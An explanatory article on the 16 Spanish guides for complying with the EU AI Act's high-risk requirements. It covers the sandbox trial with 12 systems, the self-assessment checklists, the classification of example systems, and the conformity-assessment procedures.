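# Spain's 16 guides to complying with the EU AI Act

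## What Spain published, and the EU law behind it

In December 2025 the Spanish government published 16 guides that explain how companies can meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force in August 2024. Most of its rules concern high-risk systems, which the EU permits but believes need strict control, such as software that helps decide who gets a promotion or a welfare payment. The guides are not binding. They grew out of a trial programme in which Spanish authorities worked with the developers of 12 real systems, and the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) hosts them on its website.

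The set consists of two introductory guides, thirteen technical guides and a manual for the spreadsheet checklists that come with them. It runs to 761 pages, based on page counts listed by the law firm Alston & Bird. The first guide summarises the Act for newcomers. The second explains the Act's vocabulary using five invented systems, which serve as running examples in the technical guides. The table below pairs the technical guides with articles of the Act as Guide 1 does (AESIA, 2025).

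| No. | Guide | Article of the AI Act | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to the AI Act | The Act as a whole | 26 |
| 2 | Practical examples | Article 3 (definitions) | 21 |
| 3 | Conformity assessment | Article 43 | 47 |
| 4 | Quality management system | Article 17 | 44 |
| 5 | Risk management system | Article 9 | 63 |
| 6 | Human oversight | Article 14 | 36 |
| 7 | Data and data governance | Article 10 | 79 |
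| 8 | Transparency | Article 13 | 56 |
| 9 | Accuracy | Article 15 | 62 |
| 10 | Robustness | Article 15 | 73 |
| 11 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 | 79 |
| 12 | Record-keeping (logs) | Article 12 | 34 |
| 13 | Post-market monitoring | Article 72 | 38 |
| 14 | Reporting of serious incidents | Article 73 | 25 |
| 15 | Technical documentation | Article 11 | 62 |
| 16 | Checklist manual | Checklists for the subjects of Guides 4 to 15 | 16 |

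Article 15 has only five paragraphs in the Act, but three guides cover it in 214 pages, more than a quarter of the set's total.

### Dates and authorship

The Spanish files are dated 10 December 2025, as shown on the opening page of AESIA's *Guía introductoria al Reglamento de IA* (2025). Alston & Bird also give 10 December as the publication date. Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, announced the guides on 11 December, and the press release, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025), describes them as "publicadas hoy" (published today). AESIA published its own notice, *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), on 16 December.

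Some accounts wrongly date the guides to February 2026, probably because of two later posts. On 4 February, datos.gob.es (2026), the government's open data portal, described the guides as recently published. The next day, Valín (2026) wrote in *New AESIA Guidelines To Support Compliance With The AI Act*, a post for the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, that AESIA "has released" them. Neither post gives a publication date, so readers who assume the guides came out when the posts did will date them two months too late.

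The English versions came out after the Spanish ones, but the exact date is unclear because the English files keep the Spanish date of 10 December. *Spain Releases Practical Guidance to Help Companies Comply With EU AI Act* (Werner, 2025) reported on 24 December that the materials existed only in Spanish, and an early version of Covington's *Spain Issues Guidance Under the EU AI Act* said the same. An English copy of Guide 1 was online by 12 March 2026.

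The English versions also need some care because they contain translation errors. Spanish officials abbreviate the AI Act as RIA, and a diagram in the English Guide 1 translates "guías del RIA" (AI Act guides) as "guides of the river". Elsewhere, a chatbot's "salida" (output) is translated as its "departure". These errors are harmless because they are obvious, but others are easier to miss. Under a heading that correctly names Article 17, the English text places the quality management system in Article 9, which covers risk management.

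Alston & Bird, Valín and Werner all credit the guides to AESIA. But the agency's own web page, *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the publisher as the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), which is part of the ministry, and lists AESIA and other supervisory authorities as collaborators. In Guide 2, AESIA (2025) also describes SEDIA as the promoter of the work and lists the other contributors: the companies in the trial, technical assistants, a group of expert advisers and several authorities that may later enforce the Act. The ministry's press release names some of those authorities, including the data protection agency and the Bank of Spain. Early versions of the technical guides existed before the trial began in April 2025, and the companies then worked with them.

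So "the AESIA guides" is a convenient name for what was mainly a ministry project. Companies can read guidance that a supervisor writes alone as a forecast of how that supervisor will judge them, but they have less reason to read these guides that way, because a ministry published them with the supervisor's help.

### What AESIA is

Spain set up AESIA in August 2023, ten months before the EU adopted the AI Act. Rozanska notes in *AESIA's AI Guidelines* that no other member state had created a dedicated AI authority before it. The founding decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), places the agency's seat in A Coruña and attaches it to the ministry through SEDIA. The decree's preamble already mentions "guías operacionales" (operational guides) that the agency would use to spread knowledge of the coming EU rules. Alberto Gago directs the agency, according to Economía Digital's *El director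 de la Aesia* (2026). El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that the agency has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025.

The decree ties AESIA to the same state secretariat that published the guides, so the open data portal's description of it as an independent authority needs qualifying. AESIA is also one of several Spanish supervisors for AI. An annex to Guide 1, which follows a draft law, assigns it the supervision of AI in employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to public services. The annex assigns in vitro diagnostic devices to the medicines agency, insurance pricing to the insurance directorate and police uses to the data protection agency.

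### Risk levels and roles

The AI Act regulates what people do with AI rather than the technology itself, and its requirements are stricter for riskier uses. It bans a few uses, including subliminal manipulation that can cause harm, some kinds of social scoring, and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the next category, if they meet the requirements that take up most of the guides. For a third group, the Act requires only disclosure. Chatbot makers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. For everything else, such as spam filters and video games, Guide 1 mentions only basic duties like training staff. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, but a system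 built on one can still be high-risk if it is used for a high-risk purpose.

An AI system can qualify as high-risk under the Act in two ways, the first of which concerns products. Annex I lists EU safety laws for goods such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Guide 1 joins these two conditions with "or" in both its Spanish and English versions. Article 6 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires both conditions to be met, so a company that relied on the guide's wording could classify too many of its systems as high-risk.

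A system can also be high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Four of the five invented systems in Guide 2 fall under these areas. One recognises employees on camera to record their working hours, one evaluates staff for promotion, one decides on applications for social aid, and one estimates for the police how likely it is that a complaint is false. The fifth, an insulin pump that predicts a patient's needs and delivers doses automatically, falls under Annex I because it is a medical device.

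A company's duties depend on its role as well as on the system. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, for anything other than personal purposes. Guide 2 identifies the company that markets the insulin pump as the provider and the hospital that supplies it to patients as the deployer. A few pages later, however, its English text warns that a failure could endanger the life of "the person responsible for the deployment", when it must mean the patient.

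Most of the work falls on providers. A table in Guide 2 matches their duties to all thirteen technical guides except the one on post-market monitoring. It lists three guides for deployers, on human oversight, logs and incident reporting. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's obligations.

### What Articles 9 to 15 require

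Seven consecutive articles set out the core requirements for a high-risk system, and the provider must meet all of them before the system goes on the market.

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a process that continues throughout the AI system's life. The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, tests the result and repeats the process when something changes. Under Article 10, the data used to train, validate and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation that an authority can use to check compliance. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct what it did.

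Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can understand its output, and to give them clear instructions for use. Article 50 sets out a separate duty to tell members of the public when they are talking to a machine. The datos.gob.es summary of Guide 8 presents the two duties as one. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness against errors and faults, and protection against attacks.

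In addition to these requirements for the system, the Act sets rules for the provider's organisation and procedures. The provider must have a quality management system (Article 17) and put the AI system through a conformity assessment, the process of showing that it meets the requirements (Article 43). Once the system is on the market, the provider has to monitor how it performs (Article 72) and report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73).

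### Why companies lacked instructions in 2025

These articles describe results and mostly leave the method open. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Article 10 requires data that are "sufficiently representative" but gives no test for this. Rozanska considers this room for interpretation deliberate. EU product law usually works this way, with the legislator setting the goal and leaving the technical detail to harmonised standards.

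The European Commission requests a harmonised standard from the European standards organisations, whose technical committees then write it. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take it to meet the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then show by other means that their system complies. If suitable standards are missing, the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption. AESIA notes in Guide 2 that a provider that departs from these specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

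Guide 2 explains the presumption only for common specifications, and the English translation also obscures the role of standards. According to the notice at the front of each introductory guide, the recommendations are meant for use until "normas armonizadas" are approved. The term means harmonised standards, but "norma" can also mean a legal rule, and the English notice translates the phrase as "harmonised implementing rules". Valín's note for Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer similarly refers to "harmonised rules". An English reader could easily conclude that Spain was waiting for more legislation.

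In 2025 there was no harmonised standard for high-risk AI. The Commission announced the first, a quality management standard called EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The Commission guidelines that the two introductory guides cite cover prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system and general-purpose models, but do not explain how to carry out Articles 9 to 15. In December 2025 the Commission was still promising several more sets of guidelines for 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*.

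This gap was more pressing because, when the Spanish guides appeared, the duties for new Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, less than eight months away. A postponement was under discussion, but it became law only in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus amendment moved some of the requirements to December 2027, as MuyPymes' *Cómo cumplir la Ley de Inteligencia Artificial (AI Act) en pequeñas empresas* (2026) reports. SEDIA and its partners had seen the companies in the trial make progress with the draft guides while the standards were still being prepared. Guide 2 gives that experience as the reason for publishing the guides, with small firms and start-ups particularly in mind.

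## The trial programme and the self-assessment checklists (Guide 16)

SEDIA gained that experience in the trial programme, which it calls a regulatory sandbox. The programme's legal basis is BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), a decree published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, in November 2023. The EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, so the decree's reference text was a negotiating draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Act was in force by the time the companies started work in April 2025, and the programme used its final text.

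Under the decree, companies received no money, but SEDIA gave them free training, advice and a first version of the technical guides. In return, they told SEDIA how they had applied the guides and what it should improve. SEDIA used what it learned to prepare the final versions for the public. The companies stayed liable for damage that their systems caused through fault or non-compliance, and they still had to follow data protection law and the laws of their sector.

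### Choosing the 12 systems

SEDIA opened the call for applications in December 2024. The decree allowed it to include general-purpose and foundation models, but SEDIA limited the call to at most 12 high-risk systems, as the law firm ECIJA (2024) noted.

The scoring rules are in SEDIA's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), the slides for an information meeting on 9 January 2025. Out of 100 points, 30 were for the system's impact on society, business or the public interest, 25 were for the type of organisations involved, such as small firms and start-ups, and 20 were for innovation or technical complexity. The quality of the technical report counted for 10 points, and explainability, maturity and alignment with Spain's Charter of Digital Rights counted for 5 each. A system had to be already on the market or reasonably close to it, and every application had to include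 at least one small or medium-sized firm or start-up.

It is unclear how many applications SEDIA received. In Guide 2, AESIA (2025) counts 41 proposals, but the ministry reported 44 both when it announced the selection and when it closed the programme. Neither explains the difference. Three applications may have been incomplete or ineligible.

The ministry announced its provisional choice on 3 April 2025 in a press release that describes all 12 systems, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). It named the same 12 organisations when it published the guides in December.

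| Sector | Provider | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena Artificial Intelligence | Scores people's creditworthiness from their bank transactions |
| Essential services | A Galician foundation for research in information and communication technologies | Processes transcripts of calls to Galicia's 112 emergency centre |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines, for example for tobacco |
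| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds on surveillance video |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants for vacancies on the job site InfoJobs |
| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with business projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents involving vehicles and crowds in transport facilities |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix RED | Protects data flows in the remote management of electricity distribution |
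| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions about work instructions, using Google's Gemini model |
| Healthcare products | Bit&Brain | Helps to treat and prevent sleep problems using data from wearable devices |
| Healthcare products | Tucuvi Care | Monitors patients through automated phone calls |
| Healthcare products | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of metabolic disease from clinical and genetic data |

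The table uses AESIA's count of six sectors. The ministry's press release has seven headings because it lists Made of Genes separately, under in vitro diagnostic devices. More than 12 organisations took part, since a provider could bring users and development partners. The ministry expected up to 18 small and medium-sized firms and six start-ups at the first meeting, including one French organisation.

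The 12 systems are varied, but none comes under education, law enforcement, migration or justice, which make up half of the areas in Annex III. SEDIA's slides list all four among the areas it wanted to represent. The guides' advice on the invented police tool therefore did not come from a trial with a comparable product. The Airbus assistant is also an odd choice for machinery. The ministry does not explain how a tool that answers questions about instructions could be a safety component of a machine.

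### Five phases and 40 advisers

SEDIA planned for the programme to last 12 to 13 months, in five phases:

1. **Training.** Companies would study each guide through videos or classes, with extra sessions by outside experts.
2. **Analysis.** Each company would compare its system with the Act's requirements and write an adaptation plan, with estimates of the effort involved and a calendar. The checklists belong to this phase.
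3. **Implementation.** Companies would carry out the plan in short development cycles and test the changes with users.
4. **Self-assessment.** Each company would rate its system against every guide, declare that it complied and submit its documents to SEDIA and AESIA. AESIA or another body would then simulate a conformity assessment.
5. **Monitoring.** Each company would write a plan for monitoring its system once in use, and start to carry it out after SEDIA had reviewed it.

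The fourth phase had the strictest rules. Under the decree, SEDIA examined the company's quality management system, technical documentation and monitoring plan. If SEDIA was satisfied, the company had to present and defend its self-assessment. If not, the company had three months to correct the problems, and SEDIA could end the company's participation if it failed to do so. SEDIA could also ask for specific tests. Success had no legal effect outside the sandbox, so a medical device company, for example, still needed a separate assessment under medical device law.

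Forty outside experts from universities, professional bodies and business also advised the companies. SEDIA appointed them on 10 June 2025, about two months after the programme started. They could not take part as providers or users, and the appointing resolution required them to work unpaid and sign confidentiality agreements.

The programme ended with an event on 12 June 2026, a month or two later than planned. *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) reports that 11 systems completed the programme. The ministry does not name the twelfth or explain what happened to it. The decree allowed companies to withdraw for good reason and SEDIA to remove them for several other reasons, including a serious incident or a failure to commit enough resources.

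### What the trial can show

AESIA has described the sandbox in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In its notice on the guides, it presented the sandbox as an environment in which "to test a system under real conditions before its market launch". The English version of Guide 16 (AESIA, 2025) describes it as "a theoretical testing environment" that focuses on training, support and advice and includes a simulated conformity assessment.

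The description in Guide 16 fits the programme's design better. Most of the five phases consisted of training, planning, documentation and changes to the product. Only the last was mainly about systems in use, and little of it may have been carried out. When the programme ended, the ministry described three phases instead of five and did not mention monitoring, though it may just have shortened the list. The AESIA notice does report tests of technical performance, including error rates, robustness and demographic bias, but it gives no results, so readers cannot tell whether any system performed well or improved.

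So the trial mainly tested whether a development team could follow the guides. Guide 16 lists this among the sandbox's aims, and the trial does provide some evidence on it. Companies building real products worked with early versions of the guides for about eight months before SEDIA published the revised ones, whereas most official guidance is published without this kind of use.

It is much harder to find out what the companies' experience changed. The decree kept the drafts confidential until SEDIA chose to publish them. Guide 2 describes the trial's history but lists no measure that SEDIA added, dropped or rewrote because of it. Without the drafts or a list of changes, an outsider cannot tell which advice the companies tested and which SEDIA wrote beforehand and did not change.

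The guides came out six months before the closing event. According to AESIA's notice, the companies had already been through simulated conformity assessments by then. But monitoring was due to come last, so the monitoring guide probably drew on less practical experience than the guides on earlier stages. Anything the companies learned in 2026 could only go into a later edition.

The participants also had far more help than an ordinary reader of the guides will have, including free consultants and 40 experts to consult. They had chosen to apply to the programme, and their products were fairly mature. Even if they managed to use the guides, a ten-person company might not manage alone, and small firms are the readers the ministry most wants to reach. A useful test would be to give the published files to a few such companies without support and see where they got stuck.

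Published results could have answered some of these questions. The decree requires SEDIA to publish a report on its website with conclusions, good practices and recommendations, and SEDIA promised in its slides to publish a results report in addition to the updated guides. No such report appears to be public as of early December 2026. The press release on the closing event says participants shared results there but does not mention a report. In August 2026, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) described the 16 guides as the way it had shared the sandbox's results.

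The guides are a poor substitute for that report. They give instructions but don't state how many of the 12 systems had serious gaps at the start, which requirements took the most work, what compliance cost or how many companies passed the simulated assessment the first time. Confidentiality explains why SEDIA would not publish details about individual companies, but not why it gave no overall figures, since the decree allows it to use anonymised information in its conclusions.

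Spain plans more sandboxes. At the closing event, AESIA presented a plan that included new calls under a Spanish AI bill, which the government had approved on 26 May 2026. The 2023 decree could not be their legal basis for long, because it was valid for at most 36 months and expired in November 2026 at the latest. Under the bill, AESIA would run the sandbox that the AI Act requires Spain to have, and other supervisors could set up their own, according to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI* (2026) reports that the bill was still in parliament when the deadline for amendments passed on 30 June 2026.

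### Twelve checklists, possibly thirteen files

The checklists are Excel files that the companies used in the analysis phase to find out what they still had to do. Guide 16 is the manual for them. Anyone can now download and use the checklists, although some notices from the trial remain. The English manual is still marked confidential, and the first tab of each spreadsheet has a reminder of sandbox participants' duty of confidentiality.

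Guide 16 mentions 12 checklists, one for each of Guides 4 to 15, and AESIA's download page lists the same 12. Alston & Bird count 13 Excel files, probably because AESIA's zip file also contains examples from the guides, one of which is a spreadsheet. A company should therefore expect to fill in 12 checklists.

### How a checklist works

All the checklists have the same nine tabs. The first five provide information, and the company fills in the other four.

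After a cover and a short introduction, the third tab summarises each paragraph of the relevant article of the Act. The fourth lists the guiding measures, the concrete steps proposed in the corresponding guide. Each measure comes with questions that help the company judge whether it already does something similar. According to the manual, the measures come from good practice in the software industry, and unnamed national and European bodies have validated them. The fifth tab shows which measures help with which paragraphs. Its English name is "MG-Apart Ratio", although it contains no ratio, probably because the translator misread "relación", which can also mean a relationship.

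The main work starts in the sixth tab, which has one row for each pairing of a measure with a paragraph. A measure that helps with three paragraphs therefore appears three times. The company can add a row if it thinks a measure also helps with another paragraph.

In each row the company fills in two columns. One is for how difficult it expects the measure to be: high, medium or low. The other is for the measure's "maturity level", which combines two questions: has the company put the measure into practice, and has it documented it? Seven of the eight levels fit into a grid:

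| | Not implemented | Implementation under way | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not documented** | L1 | no level | L6 |
| **Documentation under way** | L2 | no level | L7 |
| **Documented** | L3 | L4 | L5 |

The eighth level, L8, means that the company considers the measure unnecessary for its system. This is a legitimate answer, because not every measure suits every system.

The grid shows that the levels do not run from worst to best, since L5 is the complete state and L6 and L7 both have documentation missing. Averaging the levels to measure progress therefore gives a meaningless figure. Two common situations also have no level. A team that is still building a measure and writing its documentation, for example, has to choose a level that is wrong about either the measure or the documentation.

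When the company selects a maturity level, the spreadsheet marks the row as diagnosed and fills in another column for the adaptation plan, based only on that level. The company then adds deadlines and estimates of effort to produce its work plan for the next phase. The difficulty rating can help it decide how much time to allow.

In this invented example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is filling in the checklist for human oversight. The measures in the table are also invented, and the last column describes the remaining work in plain words instead of the spreadsheet's codes.

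| Measure | Paragraph | Difficulty | Maturity | Work left to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let recruiters change or ignore the ranking | 14(4)(d) | Low | L6 | Document a function that already works |
| Warn recruiters not to trust the ranking too readily | 14(4)(b) | Medium | L3 | Add the warning, which exists only as a written design |
| Have two people confirm each identification | 14(5) | Low | L8 | None, because this rule is for remote biometric identification |

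The last three tabs are for additional measures, which are steps the company already takes or proposes itself. In the seventh tab, the company briefly describes each measure and names a file with the details. In the eighth, it uses an X to mark the paragraphs that each measure helps with, and in the ninth, it rates difficulty and maturity as before.

During the trial, SEDIA assessed every additional measure and marked it as pending, accepted or rejected. It consulted both internal and outside experts before rejecting one. The manual describes an accepted measure as a success for the company, because others in Spain and Europe could then use it too. For companies outside the sandbox, the manual says only that "the corresponding institution" must validate the measure, without naming that institution. AESIA's published material describes no service for this, so in practice a company that uses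 the tool today has to decide for itself whether its measure is good enough.

### What a self-rating can establish

Completing the checklists gives a company a detailed list of unfinished work, in the same format for all 12 requirements, and that alone could justify the time it takes. The maturity levels are particularly good for identifying useful practices that nobody has written down, such as the one in the first row of the example. A provider has to show an authority what it has done, so an undocumented safeguard may count for little in an inspection. The manual also recommends the exercise as preparation for the technical documentation that the Act requires.

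The checklists cannot show that a system complies with the Act. The measures are suggestions, so a company could rate all of them L5 and still break the law, or ignore several and comply by other means. The manual calls the result of the diagnosis a "theoretical gap", which is fairly careful wording on this point.

The ratings also record whether a measure exists, but not whether it works. In the invented example, the company would give its override function the same rating whether recruiters used it every day or had never noticed it. A bias test that a team ran once on poor data could get an L5, just like a thorough one. Every row also looks equally important, so a count of finished rows can look reassuring even when the missing measure is the one that protects people from serious harm.

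Companies also have reasons to rate themselves generously. A team with a launch date to meet can save work by choosing L8, and the manual does not require a reason for that choice. It does not require evidence for the guiding measures either. This mattered less in the sandbox, because SEDIA later read the documents, questioned the company and could order tests. Other companies have only the spreadsheet, but they can partly compensate by adding three columns: a link to the evidence, the reason for each L8, and the name of a person outside the development team who has checked the rating.

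## Deciding whether a system is high-risk and who must check it (Guides 1 to 4)

Before a company uses the checklists, it decides whether its system is high-risk. If so, it must also establish whether it can assess the system itself or must bring in an outside body. Guides 1 to 4 cover both decisions and describe the quality management system that every provider of a high-risk system needs.

### The five example systems

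Guide 2 gives the annex entry that makes each of the five invented systems high-risk. The last column of the table follows from the rules in Guide 3.

| System | What it does | Entry in the Act | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance control | Recognises employees on camera as they arrive and leave, and records their hours | Annex III, point 1(a) | A notified body, unless the provider has applied suitable standards |
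| Staff promotion | Evaluates employees for a new post | Annex III, point 4(b) | The provider |
| Social aid | Predicts the risk of social exclusion and decides who gets aid | Annex III, point 5(a) | The provider |
| Insulin pump | Monitors a patient and delivers insulin automatically | Annex I, Section A, point 11 | A notified body, under medical device law |
| False police reports | Estimates how likely it is that a complaint is false | Annex III, point 6(c) | The provider |

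A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Since all five systems are high-risk, readers get little help with borderline products. The only example that isn't high-risk is a variant of the attendance system that just opens a door.

### Checking the classifications

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to be public as of early December 2026.

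Even then, the guidelines will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the general principles part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*). The Spanish guides came out five months before the draft, so they could not take it into account.

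The promotion system is the clearest case, because point 4(b) names promotion decisions. Guide 2 describes the system's proposal as a determining factor in the pay for the new post, not merely an accessory one. The word "accessory" is probably left over from the Council's 2022 draft of the Act, which exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The final Act has a different test.

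Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The Act lists four kinds of system that can qualify:

- those that perform a narrow procedural task
- those that improve work a person has already finished
- those that look for departures from earlier decisions, without replacing human judgement
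- those that do preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically, is always high-risk. The promotion system does this, so it cannot use the exemption, however carefully managers review its advice. More generally, DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that an employment tool can be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the decision, as long as the tool's output heavily influences the result.

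Neither Guide 1 nor Guide 2 explains this exemption, a serious omission. A company whose tool only checks that promotion applications are complete could probably use it, but might do months of unnecessary work if it doesn't know the exemption exists. To rely on the exemption, the company has to document its reasoning before it sells the tool. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has separate sections on this self-assessment and on circumvention. Splitting a product into harmless-looking parts is unlikely to qualify it for the exemption. Hogan Lovells report that the Commission would assess the parts as one system if together they materially influence a decision.

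The social aid system also fits its entry, which covers public authorities' decisions on essential benefits. However, AESIA's summary of the entry omits the word "essential", and the example's title mentions subsidies in general. A public body that uses the example as a template should check whether its own benefit is essential, because a grant towards an electric bicycle, for example, is unlikely to count as essential.

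In the Spanish version of this example, the system decides who gets aid and sets a range, and a person then chooses the amount within it. In the English version, the system also determines the amount (AESIA, 2025), which leaves less for a person to decide. The system is high-risk in both versions.

A public authority that uses a system like this must also do its own assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. According to Guide 1, the assessment covers how, for how long and how often the authority will use the system, who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. Article 27 of the Act also applies this duty to private companies that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, although Guide 1 presents it as a public-sector duty.

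The police tool is harder to classify. Point 6(c) covers systems that assess the reliability of evidence during the investigation or prosecution of a crime. The tool assesses a complaint, possibly before any investigation has started, and AESIA does not explain why a complaint counts as evidence. A court could well agree with AESIA, because a victim's account is often the main proof that a crime took place. A wrong result could also harm a victim, so a supplier would be unwise to assume that a complaint is not evidence.

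The insulin pump meets both conditions for Annex I products, although Guide 2 mentions only that medical devices are on the list. The pump also needs an outside assessment, because the Medical Devices Regulation puts "closed-loop" systems, which measure a patient's condition and automatically adjust the treatment, in its highest risk class.

### Recording hours and opening doors

The attendance system needs no action from employees, and AESIA classifies it as high-risk. AESIA does not consider the system high-risk if the employer uses biometrics only to let staff into the building.

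The Act supports roughly this kind of boundary, but purpose is only part of it. Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. It excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity, for example when an employee presents a badge and the system checks that one claim. Recital 17 mentions access to premises as an example of such verification.

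Guide 2 does not clearly separate verification from identification. AESIA defines verification as a one-to-one comparison, but its door system compares people with "the company's database", and AESIA calls it an identification system. If the camera compares each person with the whole staff list, the exclusion may not apply. Guide 2 also allows the attendance system to use "biometric sensors" instead of cameras. A fingerprint reader would be hard to describe as remote, because employees have to touch it.

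The result therefore depends on both the purpose and the method:

| | Camera searches the staff list as people walk past | Employee presents a badge and the system checks the face |
|---|---|---|
| **Opens a door** | Not high-risk according to AESIA, but uncertain | Not high-risk |
| **Records working hours** | High-risk under point 1(a) | Probably outside point 1(a), but point 4(b) may apply |

Point 4(b) could matter because it also covers monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. It is unclear whether simply recording hours counts as such monitoring. The answer affects the cost of compliance, because providers assess point 4 systems themselves, while point 1 systems may need assessment by a notified body.

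Employers can also make a system high-risk by accident. For example, a company might buy a door system that is not high-risk and later use its logs to calculate working hours. According to AESIA's Guide 1, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The employer could then be responsible for the conformity of a product it did not build. Data protection law also restricts the use of employees' biometric data, whether or not the system is high-risk.

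### Substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment if someone substantially modifies it after it goes on the market. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the core requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed.

AESIA illustrates this with the police tool. The modification could be substantial if police start using the tool to judge suspects' statements instead of complaints, or feed it social media exchanges to look for patterns of falsehood. In the first case, the tool's accuracy on complaints is little evidence of how it would perform on suspects, and its mistakes would now harm different people. If the police force makes the change itself, it replaces the original supplier as the provider of the modified system.

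Technical changes can count too, such as a new operating system or software architecture that may affect compliance (AESIA, 2025, Guide 3). But a system can keep learning without a new assessment every time if the company described the expected changes in its technical documentation beforehand. For example, the maker of the insulin pump could set limits within which the pump may adapt to each patient.

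Guides 3 and 4 differ on whether a substantial change to a system requires a new conformity assessment. Guide 3 correctly says it does, in line with Article 43. The English version of Guide 4 says only that substantial changes "may require repeating all or part" of the assessment.

### Internal control

The simpler of the two assessment procedures is internal control, set out in Annex VI of the Act. Providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III use it, including those of the promotion, social aid and police tools. AESIA divides it into three steps:

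1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It uses the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets Articles 8 to 15. It collects the documents, makes sure they cover every requirement, and then reviews them or tests the system as needed. It also keeps a record of these evaluations.
3. It confirms that the documentation matches how it really designed and developed the system and how it monitors it after sale. Qualified staff who know the system should do this.

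The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep available to the authorities for ten years. It also adds the CE marking, the symbol manufacturers use to show that a product complies with EU law. A digital system can carry the marking in its interface.

AESIA's account could mislead a first-time provider in a few places. AESIA treats the assessment as "carried out and passed" once the provider has completed the three steps, although a system can fail it. AESIA also says that a notified body's number follows the CE marking, but not that this applies only if such a body took part.

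Guide 2 is misleading about the deadline for the assessment. It equates placing a system on the market with its first use, but under the Act, a company can place a system on the market by supplying it before anyone has used it. The assessment has to be complete by the time the system is placed on the market.

Internal control also means that no outside body examines the police tool before officers use it, whereas a camera that records working hours may need a notified body. The legislator made this choice, not AESIA. The Act allows the Commission to extend the stricter procedure to points 2 to 8 later, taking into account how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

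### Assessment by a notified body

In the Annex VII procedure, a notified body examines both the company and the product:

1. The provider applies for an assessment of its quality management system. It lists the AI systems covered, encloses their technical documentation and declares that it has not made the same application to another body.
2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17 and gives its reasons.
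3. The provider applies separately for an assessment of the AI system's technical documentation. If necessary, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and it runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory.
4. If every other reasonable method has proved insufficient, the body can make a reasoned request to examine the trained model, including its parameters.
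5. The body issues a certificate or explains its refusal. If the training data are the problem, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again.
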